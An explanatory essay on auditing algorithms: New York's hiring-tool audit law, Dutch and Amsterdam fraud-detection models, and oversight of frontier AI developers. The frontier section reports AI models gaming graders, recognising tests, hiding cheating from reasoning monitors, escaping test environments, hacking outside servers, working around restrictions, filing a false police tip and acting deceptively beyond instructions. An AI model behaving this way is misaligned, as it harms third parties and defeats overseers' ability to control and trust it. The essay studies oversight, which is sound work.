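Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, so the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample median. This can hide a large disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

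### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap between the two percentages does not measure how many employers broke the law.

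Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. These results can both be true because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also examined each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by the two combined. They found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these breakdowns, none of which was by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, the tool favoured White applicants over a non-White group by enough to breach the four-fifths rule. The others showed no clear pattern.

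Missing data make these figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of known applicants in the group, $s$ is how many of them the tool selected, and $x$ is the number of applicants with missing data. The lower limit assumes that all the applicants with missing data belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data instead had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

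The 70% is a worst case that could not hold for every group at once, and Gerchick and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. The 28% assumes that the tool rejected everyone with missing data, so neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate. Auditors could easily narrow the limits, because employers know how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected, but the law does not require employers to report that number.

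Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is not enough historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should favour no group, so the result gives no information about the tool.

Historical data can be almost as uninformative. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can publish such an audit even if little or none of the data is its own. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some underlying results for HireVue's tools. A rejected candidate could not tell from one of these reports how the tool had performed at the company that rejected her.

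Basic records were also missing. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures disappeared. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Some companies nevertheless drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. However, an employer that received a bad result could stop using the tool and publish nothing, so this does not prove that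 the auditor was lenient.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", DLA Piper reports.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

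The city did not agree to fully investigate all 17 possible violations, so it is unclear how many were real. The sample of 32 companies probably makes compliance look better than it was, because it left out employers that had not published audits.

The complaint system could not make up for this. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would receive few complaints, because candidates see only the rejection and cannot compare themselves with other applicants.

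The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including better complaint handling and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to look for violations proactively or to study why it received so few complaints.

An employer can face a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost more than $500,000. In practice, the risk has been small. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and the Comptroller found such actions rare and poorly documented. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. A separate agency, the City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's ban on discrimination.

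The department has become more assertive since a new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client warning from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department's refusal to search for violations predates Levine, so it may reconsider, but its most prominent new initiatives concern consumer issues such as pricing and subscriptions.

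New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The city has a similar problem with its own systems. In August, City & State (2026) reported that another Comptroller review had found that some risk assessments of city agencies' AI were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The prohibition gives discriminatory outcomes legal consequences, which New York's audit law does not do by itself. But someone still has to detect the discrimination, and candidates in Illinois have no published impact ratio to start from.

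### A Dutch audit that found bias

Outside reviewers had more success examining a risk profile used by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and from 2012 to 2023 the agency used the profile to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The profile's three inputs were the student's type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Young students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents received higher risk scores.

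Ethnic origin was not an input. An attribution that divided any one student's score among education, age and distance would have been completely faithful. The bias was visible only in the results for the whole student population.

After journalists reported that the agency was accusing mainly students with a migration background, the consultancy PwC and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, examined the system. The agency did not hold data on students' origins, but Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could supply group totals without revealing anyone's background. The totals, which covered more than 250,000 students, showed that students with a non-European migration background were more likely than students of Dutch origin to receive high risk scores and to be selected for checks.

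The education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Later that year, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

New York's formula could have identified the wrong group as harmed in this case, because being selected was a disadvantage. If the agency had checked 20% of one group and 10% of another, the group it checked less would have had an impact ratio of 0.5 and would have appeared to be the disadvantaged one. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues excluded two tools, including one that detected plagiarism, from their analysis.

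The Dutch reviewers had advantages that most of New York's auditors lacked. They could use the agency's own records instead of pooled or invented data, the statistics office supplied the missing demographic data, and discrimination law gave them a standard with legal consequences. But the comparison is not entirely fair to New York, because the Dutch reviews followed a public scandal and the reviewers already knew where to look. Routine annual audits cover many tools that may have nothing wrong with them. The Dutch agency had also used the profile for about a decade before anyone outside examined it this closely.

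A statistics office could also help auditors elsewhere. The EU's new rules let a bank use data on ethnic origin to test for bias but do not let it pass the data to an outside auditor. If a public office already held the data and had legal authority to link them with the bank's decisions, it could give the auditor group totals without the bank learning any applicant's origin.

### Who pays the auditor

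Employers or software vendors usually choose and pay the auditors who work under New York City's Local Law 144. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they let the employer pay for the audit. An auditor who reports bad results may therefore lose future business. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, three of whom produced more than half of the reports.

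A company can also hire several auditors and publish the most favourable report. Suppose a borderline tool has an even chance of passing each audit, depending on the sample and method. If the company commissions three independent audits, it has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one pass to publish, even if all three auditors are honest.

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen set of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more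 truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. A city could still copy most of the design. Employers would pay a fee to the city, which would assign an auditor and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the audits.

Accreditation would help against incompetence and the worst conflicts of interest. An accrediting body could require auditors to show that they understand statistics and employment law, inspect their work, and remove those who break the rules. A company could still choose the most lenient accredited auditor. To prevent that, companies would have to register each audit before it starts and file the result even if it is bad. Gerchick and colleagues recommend part of this, a public repository to which employers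 must submit their audits.

Such requirements cost money and could further reduce the small number of auditors. A city might reasonably begin with the tools that screen the most people. It would also need more precise rules, because an accrediting body can discipline auditors only for breaking existing rules. For example, Local Law 144 defines test data only as data that are not historical, so random numbers fit the definition.

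## Oversight of the companies that build frontier models

Auditors under New York's hiring law examine tools with a single job, and with the right data they can count the people a tool selected. The most capable AI models can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for someone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Such a system takes in long texts instead of a handful of features, so an overseer would learn very little from an attribution that divided the system's output among thousands of words.

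A bank's auditor asks why a model refused an applicant, but people who oversee frontier developers mostly want to know what a model might do in situations that nobody has tried, for example if someone asks it to help build a weapon. Oversight still has the same three levels. Research teams produce the evidence, managers decide what to release, and outsiders try to check both, although the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

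### Testing how a model behaves

Behavioural tests record what a model does in a given situation. Developers publish the results in a system card, a much longer version of the model card. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and the outside evaluator METR's findings were consistent with that rating.

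Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It did so because its models had broken into real systems in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. These accidents gave the company information that its planned alignment tests had not.

A planned test can prove that a model can do something dangerous. It is weaker evidence that a model will behave well after release, partly because models can often recognise tests. Training may make this worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions during reinforcement learning. A model with that tendency could do well on a test because it recognises that it is being graded.

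### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as "this is a test", and check whether these patterns are active when the model makes a choice. This could reveal something that never appears in the text the model writes.

Anthropic used this approach on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic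 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in 43% of real situations. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the internal pattern and repeating the test. If the model then misbehaved more often, its good results would deserve less trust. Without such an experiment, readers of the system card know that many results may be distorted, but not by how much.

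### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, though it looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and the model produces it while working.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its steps for a long task such as breaking into a server. Reading the reasoning may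 therefore reveal the most dangerous behaviour more often than it revealed the use of hints.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as developers don't train the useful information out of the text. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues the same year called the chance to monitor reasoning "fragile" for reasons like this. An outsider who reads a model's reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what that reasoning said.

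The recent evidence is still incomplete. A model's awareness of being tested sometimes appears only in readings of its internals, so someone who reads only its text would miss it. Apollo Research is now examining inside OpenAI whether a model's reasoning about undermining the company's controls would be detectable. For now, reasoning that describes a plan to deceive someone is a good reason to stop and investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

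### From test results to a safety case

A company can publish hundreds of pages of results without explaining why they show that the risk is acceptable. A safety case is meant to supply that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that using a system in a particular way poses no unacceptable risk. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. The developer states an objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

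Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, lists the abilities it would need, and gives test results for each. This argument fails once a model has those abilities. The developer must then show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm, which is much harder to test.

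Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Its argument about models acting against the company's intentions consists of eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training process it used, and its alignment tests. Anthropic claims no more than "unlikely" in any of the four headings, so the overall claim depends on the combined evidence being stronger than each kind alone. The combined evidence is weaker if the same fault, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, affects several kinds at once.

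One limitation Anthropic lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude could find errors in the argument, but its review is hardly an independent opinion on its own safety.

The numbered claims in a safety case let a critic attack a particular step, which is harder with a long list of scores. But Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, because adequate ones are difficult to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective.

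### What the law makes developers disclose

Three sets of rules now cover much of what frontier developers must disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws, both signed in 2025, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

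| Rules | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Technical documentation; for models with the greatest risks, also a safety framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office; companies that build on the model receive some documentation | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | The public receives the framework and model reports; the state emergency office receives the rest | Attorney general, through enforcement; no required audit |
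| RAISE Act | Safety framework; safety incidents, within 72 hours | The public receives the framework; the state receives incident reports | State officials; no required audit |

The EU code allows the most outside scrutiny. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. However, most of the resulting information goes to the AI Office, not the public.

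SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can limit what it must follow by committing to little in its framework, much as a bank under the AI Act chooses the thresholds for its own tests. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It requires companies to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a company could comply by reporting that it used none.

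The rules also differ in the harms they cover. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out emotional dependence.

Developers voluntarily disclose less than these rules might suggest. In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, rated 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though changes to the questions and to the set of companies make the two years hard to compare. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. The index measures openness, so a company could score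 well even if the results it published were alarming.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Testing only the finished model, just before release, misses much of what can go wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were running with reduced safeguards for an internal cybersecurity test, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

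In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

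OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

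The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being required to, but concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research did win the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers can discount a favourable finding if the assessors say what they could not see.

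Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them in public. That would give the auditor a criterion, which many of New York's audits lacked. For example, assessors could test each of the four supports for Anthropic's claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. But Apollo Research warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if developers give the findings no weight in their decisions.

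### How much assurance an audit could give

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion based on very different evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how far to rely on each audit.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
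| 2: Moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Years; full access to models and staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
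| 4: Very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was yet feasible.

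Some argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two versions of the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. An auditor could correctly find that Fable refuses dangerous requests and learn little about what an approved user could do with Mythos. Testing both would still not cover the versions that a company runs internally.

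By these standards, OpenAI's pilots fall between the first two levels. Apollo Research's four months would be long enough for level 2, but that level also calls for interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product roles. A list of approved interviewees makes it harder for assessors to discover that practice differs from the documents.

Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that would conduct such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The proposal includes safeguards against auditors becoming too friendly with their clients. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a developer, and at level 3 the audited company could not pay them.

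The White House has taken a looser approach. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

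In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a short level 1 review, and it would choose that firm itself, as employers do in New York.

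### A shelved model and three dismissals

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. This is a clear example of internal reviewers changing a release decision, for which earlier evidence was thin. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

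OpenAI gave up a major product launch when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 at all, so the tests evidently had some force. They found a problem with how the model tended to behave. The company's formal capability thresholds work differently. *Path to Astra*, published four weeks earlier, rated OpenAI's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given a model that rating. That result called for stronger safeguards before release.

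Outsiders still cannot judge how strict the standard was or whether other models passed it narrowly. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and the public learned of the decision only when The Wall Street Journal reported it. Withholding a model from customers does not remove the risks of using it inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out testing and monitoring for both internal use and release.

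The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers also raises the question of whether staff can speak freely to outside evaluators. On 9 October, the company said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated policies on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning.

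ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with other companies. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

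Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even one who works on safety. But whatever the truth about these three, employees now have good reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The researchers said they feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement.

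SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general. Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may share, and by letting someone other than the employee's manager settle disputes about this.

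### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's incidents are a test of whether companies disclose events that embarrass them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

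On 9 October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by the US government. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, though it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

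Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these cases and for raising its risk estimate after the first ones. But its monitoring had missed the police tip for weeks, and a company can't disclose what it hasn't detected. The incident reports that SB 53 requires might not have helped, because the law's definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A spam tip to the police would probably fall outside that definition, even though an overseer would want to hear early about a model that works around restrictions.

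A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The government responded quickly but informally. The incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

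Outside evaluators provide a check that does not depend on the company's own account. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was speeding up its model development with AI. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build its successors without human help.

### Proposals for binding rules

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

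These proposals would turn several voluntary practices into duties. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to work before a model influences its successor. A six-week assessment like Transluce's would fit within that period, but Apollo Research's four-month project would not, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the wait ends on a fixed date or when the evaluators finish.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that established companies can afford and new competitors cannot. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The estimated price of a level 2 audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could matter to a small company.

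Lawmakers can limit that effect by exempting smaller developers. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The waiting period and the power to block training would mostly restrict the companies already at the frontier, including Anthropic. The objection is stronger if those companies help choose the evaluators or write the tests, because a rival could then fail for taking a different approach to safety.

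International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, which sets deadlines for hiring auditors, but no foreign governments signed it. A government relying on the Paris Call would therefore have no promise of an alert if one of Google's models broke into a system in its country.

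## Public scrutiny and public trust

Auditors and embedded assessors usually need a law or a contract to get access to an organisation. Journalists, campaigners and the people an AI system affects often have neither, but they can demand answers in public, and sometimes they get a system changed or withdrawn. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud involved all of them, and is a useful case because the city had already taken most of the precautions experts recommend.

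### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers reviewed each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that it would investigate fewer people, and with better grounds.

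The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up its terms to produce a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can indirectly reveal ethnic origin. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

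The city also sought advice. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Its criticism led the team to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

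In May 2022, the team ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

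To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases without a problem got the reverse adjustment. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

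### Why fairness measures conflict

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the fraction of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
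| False positive share | How much of the group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many need no investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The fourth suggests the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

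A little algebra shows why the city could not equalise everything. Let $s$ be the share of a group that the model flags, $d$ the false discovery rate, and $p$ the share of the group that really warrants investigation. Then

$$\text{false positive share} = s\,d \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{s\,d}{1-p}$$

The published figures imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the team had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to exactly 13.7%, the groups would have been equal on the city's measure, but the false positive rate would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. This is because the model would have wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in each group, while a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. When $p$ differs between groups, both measures can be equal across groups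 only if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

The values of $p$ are uncertain because they depend on investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the gap between 47% and 60% reflects their bias.

Lighthouse Reports found that the city's correction narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. The correction also put full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, at a greater disadvantage. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents.

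Equalising one measure also does not make a model lawful. Deman (2026) argues that the EU AI Act can help reduce bias in algorithms, but that existing non-discrimination law still determines what counts as discrimination. A court could therefore ask Amsterdam to justify a gap that the city chose not to measure.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing both biases from the first test.

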